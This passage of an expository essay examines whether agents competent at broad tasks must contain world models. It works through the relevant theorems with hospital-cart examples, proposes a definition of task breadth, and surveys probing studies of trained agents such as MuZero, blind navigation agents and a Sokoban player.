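Suppose an agent keeps its regret below 0.1 on all but 5 percent of tasks, with sequences of up to 100 steps. By the paper's formula, the chance that a recovered probability is off by more than about 0.105 is at most 3 percent. But the formula assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which seems doubtful because an agent that misjudges one transition will probably fail on many of the tasks that use it.

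Having only a partial model can also shorten an agent's search for a plan. A planner that guesses among 20 actions at each step needs 64 million attempts on average to find one particular sequence of six actions. If only five of the actions are relevant and the planner ignores the rest, it needs 15,625. But if it leaves out an action it needs, it never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore add a version that occasionally tries the ignored actions.

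In the test with three blocks, a language model predicted the results of a robot's actions. The search found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average when the model considered only the actions it judged possible, but found none within the limit of four simulations when it considered all actions. These results, from only four runs, suggest that ignoring most of the world can help a planner, but the experiment didn't test whether competent agents develop partial models by themselves.

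### Models that only have to get the values right

A planner can also ignore some details of the transitions it uses. To evaluate an action, it typically takes a function that assigns a value to each state, averages that value over the states the action might lead to, and adds any immediate reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if these calculations give the same results under both.

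Suppose the pharmacy is in room 3, in the middle of the corridor, and the wheels never slip. Rooms 2 and 4 are then equally valuable, since each is one step away. A model in which driving left from room 5 takes the cart to room 2 instead of room 4 still gives the correct value for that action. The cart could plan trips to the pharmacy perfectly with this model, but it would go wrong if asked to stop at room 4.

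Adding functions removes this freedom. For each combination of state and action, a model has to predict the correct average of each function, which gives one equation per function. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, each new function therefore supplies 100 equations. In general, for m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues show that the set of adequate transition functions has a dimension of at most

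|S| × (|S| × |A| − mk)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With five independent policies, which is enough to cover all five actions, the limit is 1,000 for ten functions, 500 for fifteen and zero for twenty, when only the true transition function is left. With a single policy, twenty functions still leave up to 1,600 dimensions, because that policy provides no information about the actions it never takes. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds nothing.

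The functions can't all come from one reward, however. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, consider models that give the correct long-run value of every possible policy for a single reward. Many models can meet this standard. If the corridor has a window and the weather never affects the cart's reward, a model can predict any weather and still meet the standard. Yet planning with any of these models yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. This single reward therefore doesn't require a planner to model the weather, however well the planner has to perform.

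Value equivalence is a principle for designing models, and it doesn't prove that a controller must have one. The evidence for it comes from three simple test environments, where small models trained to get values right led to better policies than equally small models trained to predict the next state. The 2020 paper suggests that the principle also helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

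### From one goal to many

Many agents have no separate model and instead store values, which are estimates of the future reward each action will bring in each state. How much of the transition function an observer can recover from these values depends on both the goals and the world (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026, *Inverting the Bellman Equation*).

In the slippery corridor, with the pharmacy back in room 5, suppose being in room 4 is worth 0.89 and being in room 3 is worth 0.79. Driving right from room 3 leads to one or the other. If the cart's stored value for driving right is 0.88, the average over the two outcomes, then driving right must work nine times in ten. The stored values for one goal therefore reveal a probability that the cart's policy doesn't constrain at all. But the cart can be competent at that goal without storing any values, because a table of best actions would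 work equally well. Yamin and colleagues needed a similar assumption, beyond competence, to recover predictions from an agent's memory.

Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without chance, stored values for almost any single reward are enough to identify every transition. The exceptions are rewards that give two states the same value, as when the pharmacy is in room 3. If actions can lead anywhere at random, their guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. If each action has at most N possible outcomes and the observer knows what they are, N − 1 typical goals are enough, so the slippery corridor needs only one. They also show that extra information about a single goal can't generally replace extra goals. For worlds with four or more states, they construct cases in which no single reward is enough to identify the transitions, even if the observer has the values of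 every policy at every discount factor.

In FourRooms, a simulated grid of four connected rooms, one goal was enough for near-perfect recovery of the world model when moves were reliable. Four were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and twenty when it could be teleported at random. In another test, agents learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The model extracted from them was accurate enough to plan for target speeds, which they had never trained on, although the theory gives no guarantee for so few goals. Agents may therefore contain more information than their tasks require.

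An observer who sees only policies learns about the world more slowly. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, each optimal policy supplies at most 46 bits, while recording the full transition function to the nearest hundredth takes about 7,200 bits. The observer would need the optimal policies for at least 155 different rewards, and probably many more, because policies for similar rewards are largely the same. The diagnostic goals of Richens and colleagues are much more informative.

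A controller needs to know more as its tasks test more. For one reward, it may need to know only the best action in each state. For a family of tasks in one part of the world, it may need only the transitions in that part. To be competent at well-chosen tests of every transition, it needs the whole transition function. Even that leaves some questions open, as Nayebi shows with a world in which every action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A hidden coin toss might decide the next state regardless of the action, or the action might reverse the effect of the coin. The transition function is the same in both cases, but the other action would have changed the outcome only in the second.

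## What counts as a broad task

The breadth premise is that a controller must perform well on many goals or in many environments. But competence at a million one-step goals can leave every transition probability undetermined. A single task that requires the controller to output a number between 0 and 1 can force it to maintain a whole belief. Rejecting the thermostat as a counterexample because it is too narrow therefore requires a definition of narrowness based on more than the number of tasks.

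Breadth could be measured by the number of goals, their depth, the spread of environments, or the presence of separating tasks, on which different beliefs about the world call for different actions.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the hospital cart has a thousand goals: to reach the pharmacy in room 5 within five steps, within six, and so on up to 1,004. Driving right in every room on the way is the best action for all of them, whether the wheels grip nine times in ten or one time in ten. The thousand goals therefore require no more knowledge of the corridor than any one of them does. Real sets of tasks can overlap in the same way. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a robot needs the same skill, picking up a red block, whether its job is to build a tower, clear the table or sort by colour.

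A robot might earn a single reward, for doing whatever is written on a card drawn at random each morning. Its only goal is to obey the card. But if the cards include the either-or goals that Richens and colleagues used to recover transition probabilities, a competent robot's policy must contain the whole transition function.

A chess program also has one goal, to win. If knights moved three squares along and one across, instead of two and one, the best move would be different in many positions where a knight can attack the king and queen together under the real rules. Like the robot's card, the position on the board determines which facts about the game matter for the next move. Some facts rarely matter, so a program that lacked the rule for en passant, a special pawn capture, would choose the wrong move only occasionally and might still beat most opponents.

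The last case is a long task with a fixed routine. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can repair a machine through a series of predetermined actions, each of which must have the right result. With 20 actions, the goal has a depth of 20. But when repair is the robot's only option, its best action is always the next one on the list, however likely that action is to work.

In the full example, the robot can also succeed by fetching an engineer. Suppose it would find one 60 percent of the time. If each of the 20 repair steps works 99 percent of the time, the whole repair succeeds with probability 0.82, so the robot should attempt it. If each step works 95 percent of the time, the probability is 0.36, so the robot should look for an engineer. The choice depends on whether each step's reliability is above or below about 97.5 percent, which the routine alone never tested.

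| Case | Goals | Depth | Environments | What competence requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy deadlines | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | which way to drive |
| Written orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | whatever the cards test |
| Chess | 1 | 1 | 1 | most of the rules |
| Repair routine | 1 | 20 | 1 | the list of steps |

None of these cases varies the environment, but a wide range of environments can be as undemanding as a long list of goals. A cart that always drives right will reach the pharmacy in a thousand corridors that differ only in their floors. By contrast, Yamin and colleagues simulated a corridor with only two versions, one with normal controls and one with reversed controls. For either destination, the command that worked at the fork in one version failed in the other. Richens and Everitt rule out the undemanding kind of variety by assuming that some change in the environment's probabilities changes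 the best policy.

### Any set of goals can be one goal

The robot with the cards shows a general problem with counting. If an agent receives its goal as an input, we can treat the goal as part of what it observes and say that it has a single task. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) sets out the conversion. Each state of the new problem is a pair, made up of a state s of the old problem and a goal g. The reward for a pair is whatever the old problem would have paid in that state for that goal, and the new transition function is

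P\*((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise

A problem in which a cart moves among five rooms and has three possible destinations can be rewritten as a problem with one reward and 15 states, one for each pair of room and destination. The destination never changes during a trip, and the room changes as it did before. Any policy that is optimal in the new problem is also optimal in the old one.

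Engineers routinely use this conversion. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robots that act on images and written instructions, draws each goal at random and makes it part of the state. The reward is 1 if the robot gets close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise, which makes the setup almost identical to that of the robot with the cards.

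The conversion also works in reverse. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) notes that any ordinary decision problem can become one with many goals if we add a goal to the observation and let the reward depend on it. We could describe a chess program as having a separate goal for each position, to win from there, without changing its moves.

The number of environments also depends on how the task is described. Yamin and colleagues observe that their agents, which must work out which environment they are in, can equally be described as being in a single environment with a hidden fact that stays fixed during each episode. Depth depends on the description too. "Visit room 2 and then room 4" has two sub-goals, but if the state includes a light that comes on once the cart has visited room 2, the same instruction becomes "be in room 4 with the light on", which has one.

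The best action in each situation, for each way the world might be, stays the same under all these changes of description. In the earlier two-room world, an engineer learned two bits from the cart's best policy for reaching the pharmacy, one for the better button in each room. If the cart may also be ordered to the ward, its best policy for those orders is to press the other button in each room, so the engineer learns nothing more.

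The two-room world also shows how a measure of breadth can overstate the number of bits. With two rooms and two orders, the converted problem has four states, and Harwood and colleagues' formula, n log m, gives four bits instead of two. The formula assumes that nothing is known about how a four-state world works. In nearly all such worlds, pressing a button might change the order, and the same button might work differently under different orders. The engineer knew from the start that neither was possible. A measure of breadth can therefore stay the same when a problem is redescribed only if the list of possible worlds also stays the same.

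### Separating tasks with real weight

These cases suggest defining breadth relative to a list of ways the world might be. A set of tasks is broad to the extent that, for each pair of possibilities on the list, some situation with significant weight requires different actions. A situation requires different actions if no single action is good enough under both possibilities, and its weight is how often it arises multiplied by the loss from choosing wrongly.

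Cifuentes gives a small example of a goal that separates worlds and one that doesn't. Five cells stand in a row, and an agent that pushes outwards from either end returns to the middle cell. Moving left works with probability p_L and moving right with probability p_R. If the goal is to be in the middle eventually, at least two different policies succeed with certainty, whatever these probabilities are. A second goal requires an agent in the middle to go to one end and then return to the middle on the very next step. The agent succeeds with probability p_L if it always moves left and p_R if it always moves right, so its best policy depends on which probability is larger. If p_L is 0.6 and p_R is 0.8, always moving left succeeds 75% as often as the best policy, which is a failure rate of 0.25. The second goal therefore separates this world from its mirror image, where the two probabilities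 are swapped, only for agents whose failure rate must be below 0.25.

Most of the theorems contain a version of this condition.

| Result | Possibilities to tell apart | What separates them | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* | two posteriors | a game in which no strategy is optimal for both | anything above zero |
| Richens and colleagues | two values of a transition probability | an either-or goal with a different best opening | every goal counts |
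| Richens and Everitt | two causal models | a shift after which the best decisions differ | every shift counts |
| Yamin and colleagues | two environments | disjoint sets of good actions at a shared state | ργ^T × gap |
| Nayebi | two histories | opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ | q × c(γ) |

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* requires perfect play, so even a very rare game counts. His setup also avoids the redescription problem, because the late message Y is an observation and also determines the game. The thresholds of Yamin and colleagues and of Nayebi both take the form of half the frequency times the loss from an error, because a controller that can't tell two cases apart can still be right half the time.

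How often a type of task occurs can matter a great deal. Nayebi considers bets that fall into separate blocks, such as bets about lifts and bets about floors, and derives a limit on how often an agent can confuse histories that call for opposite bets within a block. Suppose the agent's average regret is 0.01 and the margins are 0.25. If a block makes up half of all bets, the agent can confuse such histories in at most 6 percent of cases. If it makes up one bet in a hundred, the formula gives a limit of 300 percent, which places no restriction on the agent.

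These theorems fit the definition loosely in several places. First, they differ over who has to tell the possibilities apart. In Wentworth's theorem and in the memory results of Yamin and colleagues and Nayebi, the controller meets both cases and has to remember which one it is in. Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose policy suits the single actual world, and an outside observer uses that policy to rule out other worlds. The agent may never have distinguished anything, since a designer could have done it in advance. A separating task therefore shows what information a policy must carry, but it shows something about memory only if the controller meets both cases and can no longer see the evidence when it has to act.

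Comparing possibilities in pairs can also miss information the controller needs. Yamin and colleagues call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and state. Two environments can fail this test without requiring separate memories. If driving right and waiting are both good in one corridor, and waiting and driving left are both good in another, the cart can wait in either. If there is also a third corridor where only driving right and left are good, every pair still shares a good action, but no action is good in all three, so the cart needs some information about where it is. The definition would give this set of tasks a score of zero, which is too low.

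Richens and Everitt's stated assumption, that at least one pair of probability distributions has different best policies, is too weak to separate environments on its own. Their theorem can recover a whole causal model because it also requires competence under every mixture of shifts and excludes finely balanced environments. Nayebi's even-odds bets separate two probabilities only if they lie on opposite sides of one half.

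Despite these gaps, the definition handles the hard cases better than any count does. A task can have many goals without being broad, as in the example of the thousand deadlines, and it can be broad without having many goals, as in the examples of the robot with the cards and the chess program. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest that there are probably many small sets of simple tasks that would each, in principle, require enough knowledge to generalise to any task.

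### Scoring a four-cell corridor

This definition refers only to tasks and possible worlds, so in principle we can measure breadth before looking inside any agent. We would list the possible dynamics, work out the best action under each, and weight the differences by how often they arise.

Suppose a cart always receives its orders in cell 3 of a corridor with four cells. It can press left or right. We list four possible worlds:

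- Good grip: every move works 90 percent of the time.
- Poor grip: every move works 50 percent of the time.
- Wet patch: driving right from cell 3 works 10 percent of the time, and every other move works 90 percent of the time.
- Reversed controls: pressing left drives the cart right and pressing right drives it left, with good grip.

The cart can receive four orders. Three are to reach cell 4, to reach cell 1, and to reach either end, each as quickly as possible. The fourth is an urgent order, which requires the cart to be in cell 4 after one move. For this order, the cart can instead call a porter, who succeeds 70 percent of the time. The table gives the best first action.

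| World | Cell 4 | Cell 1 | Either end | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grip | right | left | right | right |
| Poor grip | right | left | right | porter |
| Wet patch | right | left | left | porter |
| Reversed controls | left | right | left | left |

In the wet world, a cart that can go to either end should head for cell 1, which takes 2.2 moves on average, rather than cell 4, which would take ten.

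If cell 4 is the only destination, the cart's best action distinguishes reversed controls from the other three worlds but doesn't distinguish those three from one another. Now suppose the hospital uses all four kinds of order, with 60 percent for cell 4, 30 percent for cell 1, 9 percent for either end and 1 percent urgent. The next table gives the percentage of orders that distinguish each pair of worlds.

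| Pair of worlds | Cell 4 only | All four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Good grip, poor grip | 0 | 1 |
| Good grip, wet patch | 0 | 10 |
| Poor grip, wet patch | 0 | 9 |
| Good grip, reversed | 100 | 100 |
| Poor grip, reversed | 100 | 100 |
| Wet patch, reversed | 100 | 91 |

Orders to cell 1 add no information beyond what orders to cell 4 provide. If the four worlds are equally likely, an observer who sees a competent cart's best action for cell 4 gains 0.81 bits, and still has 0.81 bits after seeing its best action for cell 1. The urgent order alone gives 1.5 bits, so one well-chosen task can be broader than two ordinary ones. The urgent order and the order for either end together identify the world.

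The urgent order also depends only on the next step. Competence at one-step goals need not reveal any transition probability, but this order can test the cart's grip because the list fixes the porter's success rate at 70 percent in every world, which gives a fixed rate to compare the cart against. If the porter's reliability were as uncertain as the floor's, the order would show only which of the two was more reliable.

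How much a wrong choice matters depends on how often it comes up and how much it lowers the chance of success. For an urgent order, calling the porter succeeds with probability 0.7, while driving succeeds with probability 0.9 under good grip and 0.5 under poor grip. The wrong choice therefore lowers the chance of success by 0.2 in either world. A cart that treats the two worlds alike loses half of that on average, on one order in a hundred. This amounts to one delivery in a thousand, too few for most hospitals to notice.

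At the other extreme, every order separates good grip from reversed controls, but a cart can often find out which it has by trying. If it heads for cell 4, presses right and ends up in cell 2, it can correct itself with about two extra moves, which it has time for unless the order is urgent.

### How far the measurement can go

The score depends on the list of worlds. Someone could make the cart's job look broad by listing only good grip and reversed controls, since even the single destination would separate those two worlds, or make it look narrow by listing a hundred levels of grip. Harwood and colleagues avoid this choice by considering every possible transition function. They stress that the way a task divides these worlds, according to which policy is best, is a geometric fact that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. But if we then treat all worlds as equally likely, every reward that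 isn't constant gets the same score, so the measure can't distinguish a demanding goal from an easy one. A useful score needs a list of plausible alternatives, chosen before anyone knows what the agent contains.

How often a situation arises can also depend on the agent. The hospital decides how often it sends urgent orders, but a chess player's style affects which positions it meets. Yamin and colleagues therefore count only states that every near-optimal policy is likely to reach. This is cautious because it gives no weight to situations that a good agent could avoid.

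For most practical tasks, nobody can calculate the best actions. Instead, one can train two agents on a mixture of the possible worlds, tell only one of them which world it is in, and compare their scores. A large gap suggests that the tasks separate the worlds, and finding it doesn't require examining either agent's memory. In the experiment by Yamin and colleagues, memoryless agents succeeded every time with a label for the environment and 19 percent of the time without one, a gap of 81 points. But committing to one arm would have succeeded half the time, so ignorance of the environment accounts for only 50 of those points. The other 31 arose because the unlabelled agent failed to learn even that simple policy, so a gap between trained agents can make a task look broader than it is.

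## What trained agents with narrow tasks turn out to know

The selection theorems set a low minimum on what a competent narrow agent must contain, but training could still leave it with far more knowledge than its task requires. If agents with one job routinely ended up with accurate world models, the proofs would still need the breadth premise, but it would hardly matter to people building agents. Richens and colleagues couldn't test this in their small random environment because they had built a model into every agent. Other researchers have trained agents without a built-in model, or let an agent's model develop during training, and then looked for facts about the environment in the agents' activations and behaviour.

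### What a probe can show

The usual tool is a probe, like the one Yamin and colleagues used to identify an agent's environment. Suppose a neural network drives the hospital cart, and an engineer wants to know whether the network represents which room the cart is in. She records the network's activations and the cart's true room at each step of a few thousand trips, trains a probe to predict the room from the activations, and tests the probe on new trips.

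If the probe fails, the network may still represent the room in a form that the probe can't detect. Most probes are linear, so they can only add up activations with fixed weights. The choice of what to predict can also matter. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites probes of networks trained on the board game Othello. The results depended on whether the probe was predicting the colour of each piece or whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

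If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the cart may not use it. If each room has its number painted on the wall, the number is in the camera image and in the activations of almost any network that processes the image, including one with random weights. A large probe might also work out the room itself from indirect evidence. Careful experiments therefore compare a probe of the trained agent with a probe of an untrained copy, or with one that receives only the raw observations. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

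Most probes also test for a state representation rather than a world model. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) distinguishes the two even in networks designed to predict, because a network can represent a variable and still update it wrongly from one step to the next. Evidence of a transition model has to come from predictions about the effects of actions, preferably including actions the agent wouldn't take.

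### Atari players

In an appendix to *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) reported an early attempt to probe game-playing agents, with a puzzling result. They used the source code of 22 Atari games to find where each game stores facts such as the ball's position, the score and the number of lives left. They mainly wanted to compare networks that learn from images without playing, but they also probed agents that had each learned one game over 50 million steps.

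Each probe had to pick a variable's exact value from 256 possibilities. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, for five of the games and for all 22 together. The baseline always guesses the variable's most common value.

| Game | Agent's score in the game | Baseline | Untrained network | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
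| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Average of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

In 20 of the 22 games, the probes did better on a network with random weights than on the trained agent. Training seems to have removed information about the state, or at least made it harder to read.

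The Pong agent shows why a failed probe is weak evidence of ignorance. A score of 21 is a perfect win, and the agent could hardly achieve that without responding to the ball's position. Perhaps its network represents something more useful, such as how far the ball is above or below the paddle, from which a linear probe can't recover exact screen positions. The positions were available in the images, because a network of the same design trained directly to output the variables scored 0.87 on Pong.

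Five of the 22 agents finished with a score of zero or less, so their results aren't evidence about competent agents. Anand and colleagues call the test preliminary. It suggests that an agent trained for one score in one game needn't keep a readable record of what is on the screen, but it didn't measure whether the agents could predict the effects of their actions.

### A memory that favours relevant facts

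Atari games show nearly everything on the screen, but an agent that can't see the relevant facts has to remember them, and researchers can then measure what it remembers. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained agents in a T-shaped maze in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. A sign at the start shows whether the treasure is up or down at the end of a 50-step corridor. The task is about as narrow as a memory task can be, with one goal and two possible layouts.

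Researchers estimated the mutual information between the agent's memory and the correct belief about the state, meaning the number of bits one provides about the other, instead of training a probe to name the state. In the maze without random moves, the belief covers 102 combinations of position and layout, so it contains at most 6.67 bits. The estimate for the best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with an estimate below 5 bits earned the highest possible reward.

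Steering well requires much less. The agent only has to recognise the crossroads and remember one bit, the direction on the sign. Some of the extra information may be a by-product, since a memory that changes at every step also reveals how many steps have passed. The training method is another reason, because these agents learned to estimate the value of each action. Each step of delay makes the treasure worth 2 percent less, so the right estimate depends on the distance to it. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating values generally requires a richer memory than acting optimally does.

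Lambrechts and colleagues then added hidden quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy readings of them. During training, the memory's information about the maze rose and its information about the drifting quantities fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. But with four such quantities, the memory still contained more bits about them in total than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. Wentworth's theorem describes a memory that contains nothing irrelevant, and these agents' memories moved towards that but did not reach it.

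The same pattern appeared in a second environment, where the agent climbs a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. In both environments, the measurements are of the agent's beliefs about the current state, so they don't show whether it could predict the results of its moves.

### A learned model that is accurate only for familiar actions

MuZero, the game-playing program that plans with a learned model, allows a more direct test of transition knowledge. Its model takes a compressed version of the present situation and a sequence of actions, and predicts the rewards that will follow rather than the next screen. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared these predictions with what happened in three environments: balancing a pole on a moving cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two and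 20 for Breakout. Each agent had one environment without randomness and one reward, so its task was narrow except in the variety of situations within a game.

For the agents' own behaviour, the models' predictions were close to perfect over short horizons, but the error grew steadily with the number of steps, up to the limit of ten (five for Breakout). By this measure, the models did not meet even value equivalence, the looser standard that considers only values.

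The model predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. He and colleagues found this by ranking every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, these predictions were badly wrong, so the agent couldn't have used an early model to judge how good those later policies were.

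MuZero normally searches for a plan with help from a second network, which suggests promising actions. Jinke He and colleagues removed the suggestions and let the program search freely, estimating the value of each plan by playing it out inside the model. Free search worked when the learned model was replaced with the true rules of the environment. With the learned model, it worked far less well on pole balancing and failed completely on spacecraft landing and Breakout. The suggestions had kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

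The complete program still performed well, and better with its search than without. It was therefore a competent controller with an explicit, usable model, but the model was reliable only for behavior close to the program's own. Similarly, a cart that always drives right might have an excellent model of driving right and a useless one of driving left. Its task would never expose the error, and no theorem about a single goal rules out such an error.

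### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues studied networks that predict sequences and don't control anything, so the selection theorems don't apply to them directly. The networks are still a useful comparison because each was trained on a single task and performed it extremely well.

One network learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately from their shapes, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law.

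They trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

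Force is a demanding test because it depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. The network could therefore predict positions well without representing that mass accurately. But this can't explain the whole failure, because a network that represented everything except the planet's mass should still have produced a force that falls with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas had this property.

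They also tested networks on a track similar to the hospital corridor, with up to five positions in a row. The networks read a list of moves (left, right or stay) and predicted the next move. The researchers then gave each position a random label, trained the networks on a few labelled examples and checked whether they treated lists alike when the lists ended in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for the five-position track, while an older recurrent design scored 0.78.

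The next move each network rated most likely was always legal, but this is a weak sign of competence. Staying put is always legal, so a network could score 100 percent by predicting it every time.

In Othello, the networks' preferred moves were legal about 90 percent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the real one. The original task requires distinguishing two boards only when their legal moves differ, now or later in the game. The network seems to have learned mainly the differences that affect the next move.

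Poor adaptation, like a failed probe, doesn't prove that the network lacks the knowledge, because a few rounds of further training may fail to draw on it. But that distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to reuse the network on a new task.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Some agents trained on simple-sounding tasks have learned a good deal. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in a simulated house, with instructions such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west". The agents sensed only their own movement, without vision or touch, and nothing in their design favoured making maps.

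The agents reached the goal 95 percent of the time in houses they had never been in, but almost never did without memory. They followed walls. Although they had no collision sensor, a linear probe on their memory identified with 98 percent accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision.

To test whether an agent's memory contained a map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw the floor plan near the agent's route from the agent's memory at the end of the trip. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5 percent on average. Some of this accuracy came from the decoder itself, a fairly large network that could learn what houses usually look like. But the overlap was only 12.5 percent when the decoder worked from the memory of an untrained network taken along the same routes, so the difference must come from what the agents had learned to store.

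In another experiment, Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory was useful by copying an agent's final memory into a second blind agent and giving it the same trip. On a scale where 100 means always arriving by the shortest route, the first agents scored 62.9 and the second agents 85. Second agents that started with a blank memory, or with an untrained network's memory, scored 13 points lower than those with the real one, so 13 points is a fairer estimate of how much the memory helped. The second agents cut out detours that the first had made. They could also make the return trip just as efficiently, which a list of the first agent's moves would not easily allow.

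The memory could support some travel without any sensing. A second agent, trained to travel with its movement sensor switched off, could often complete trips of up to 5 metres using only the copied memory and its own previous actions. It had to keep track of the effects of its moves, including collisions. A map of a building is itself partly a model of transitions, because the position of the walls determines whether the agent can move forward.

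These agents are poor examples of agents with narrow tasks, because they trained in 483 scenes with different starting points and goals, and nobody told them which building they were in. Two buildings with walls in different places require different moves, so training included many separating tasks, and a blind agent could identify its building only by remembering its collisions.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in one building at a time, using fixed coordinates that told each agent exactly where it was. These agents took almost perfectly direct routes, with no wall-following, and failed every trip in a new building. The number of buildings and the coordinate system changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. It also covers only the agents' routes and success rates, not the contents of their memories. Still, an agent that can take the shortest route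 between many pairs of points must contain a lot of information about where the walls are, though that information would be in the network's permanent weights and would not help in other buildings.

Results were mixed for agents that could see. On the overlap measure, the decoder did slightly worse with a trained agent's memory (40.1 percent) than with an untrained agent's (42.9 percent). On a measure that weights walls and open floor equally, it did better with the trained agent's memory (61.8 percent against 53.1 percent). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight lets agents use simpler strategies.

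### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained only on this game, with no built-in transition model or planning procedure.

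Researchers trained linear probes on an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The probes predicted two facts about each square of the board: from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. They were accurate far more often when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board, so the predictions didn't just come from the probes' own computation. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed a connected route from each box to a target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate as it kept computing.

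To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent towards the first square of the long route. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent solved the puzzle the long way, after changes to each of the network's three layers. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

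| Route that was changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| The agent's own, random control | 34 | 30 | 28 |
| A box's | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| A box's, random control | 32 | 31 | 4 |

These results are much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because they show that the plans influence what the agent does. There is less evidence that the agent evaluates a plan by predicting its consequences, and it comes mainly from examples in which the agent began to form an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues also found that the agent adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, which had never happened in training. An agent would need some grasp of how walls affect movement to do that.

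Sokoban has one reward and one fixed set of rules, but the agent trained on many levels and had to solve new ones. Each level is in effect a separate task, like each position in chess, and a push that solves one can ruin another. A lookup table of good moves would satisfy the theorems, but there are far too many possible boards for a network to store such a table. This may explain why training produced something like planning, which no theorem requires.

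### Changing the number of tasks

The studies so far differ in their agents, environments and measurements, so comparing them can't show how much task breadth contributes. A direct test would keep the environment the same, vary how many tasks an agent learns in it, and compare agents that perform equally well.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, comes close, though with networks that answer questions instead of controlling anything. The world consists of the positions of 5,075 real cities. The seven kinds of question include the distance between two cities and whether one city lies inside a triangle formed by others. The networks receive code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. Park trained separate networks on one, two, three or all seven kinds.

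Networks trained on a single kind of question reached high accuracy, except for one that couldn't learn its task alone. A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from most of them. But their internal arrangements of the cities were very different, with a threadlike structure for distances and a smooth sheet for angles. Networks trained on two or three kinds of question had more similar arrangements, even when their training had no kind of question in common. Average similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in most layers, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement apart from rotation and size.

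More tasks therefore made the networks more alike, but one task was often enough for them to learn the map. This is less surprising given that the distances between all pairs of cities determine the map, except for its orientation and whether it is mirrored. A single kind of question can therefore distinguish nearly all possible worlds, and Park's experiment varied the number of tasks more than their breadth.

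Even in the network trained on all seven kinds of question, learning from one kind didn't always carry over to the others. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the network on one kind of question about them at a time. Training on distance questions let it answer only distance questions about the new cities, while training on angle questions improved its answers to every kind.

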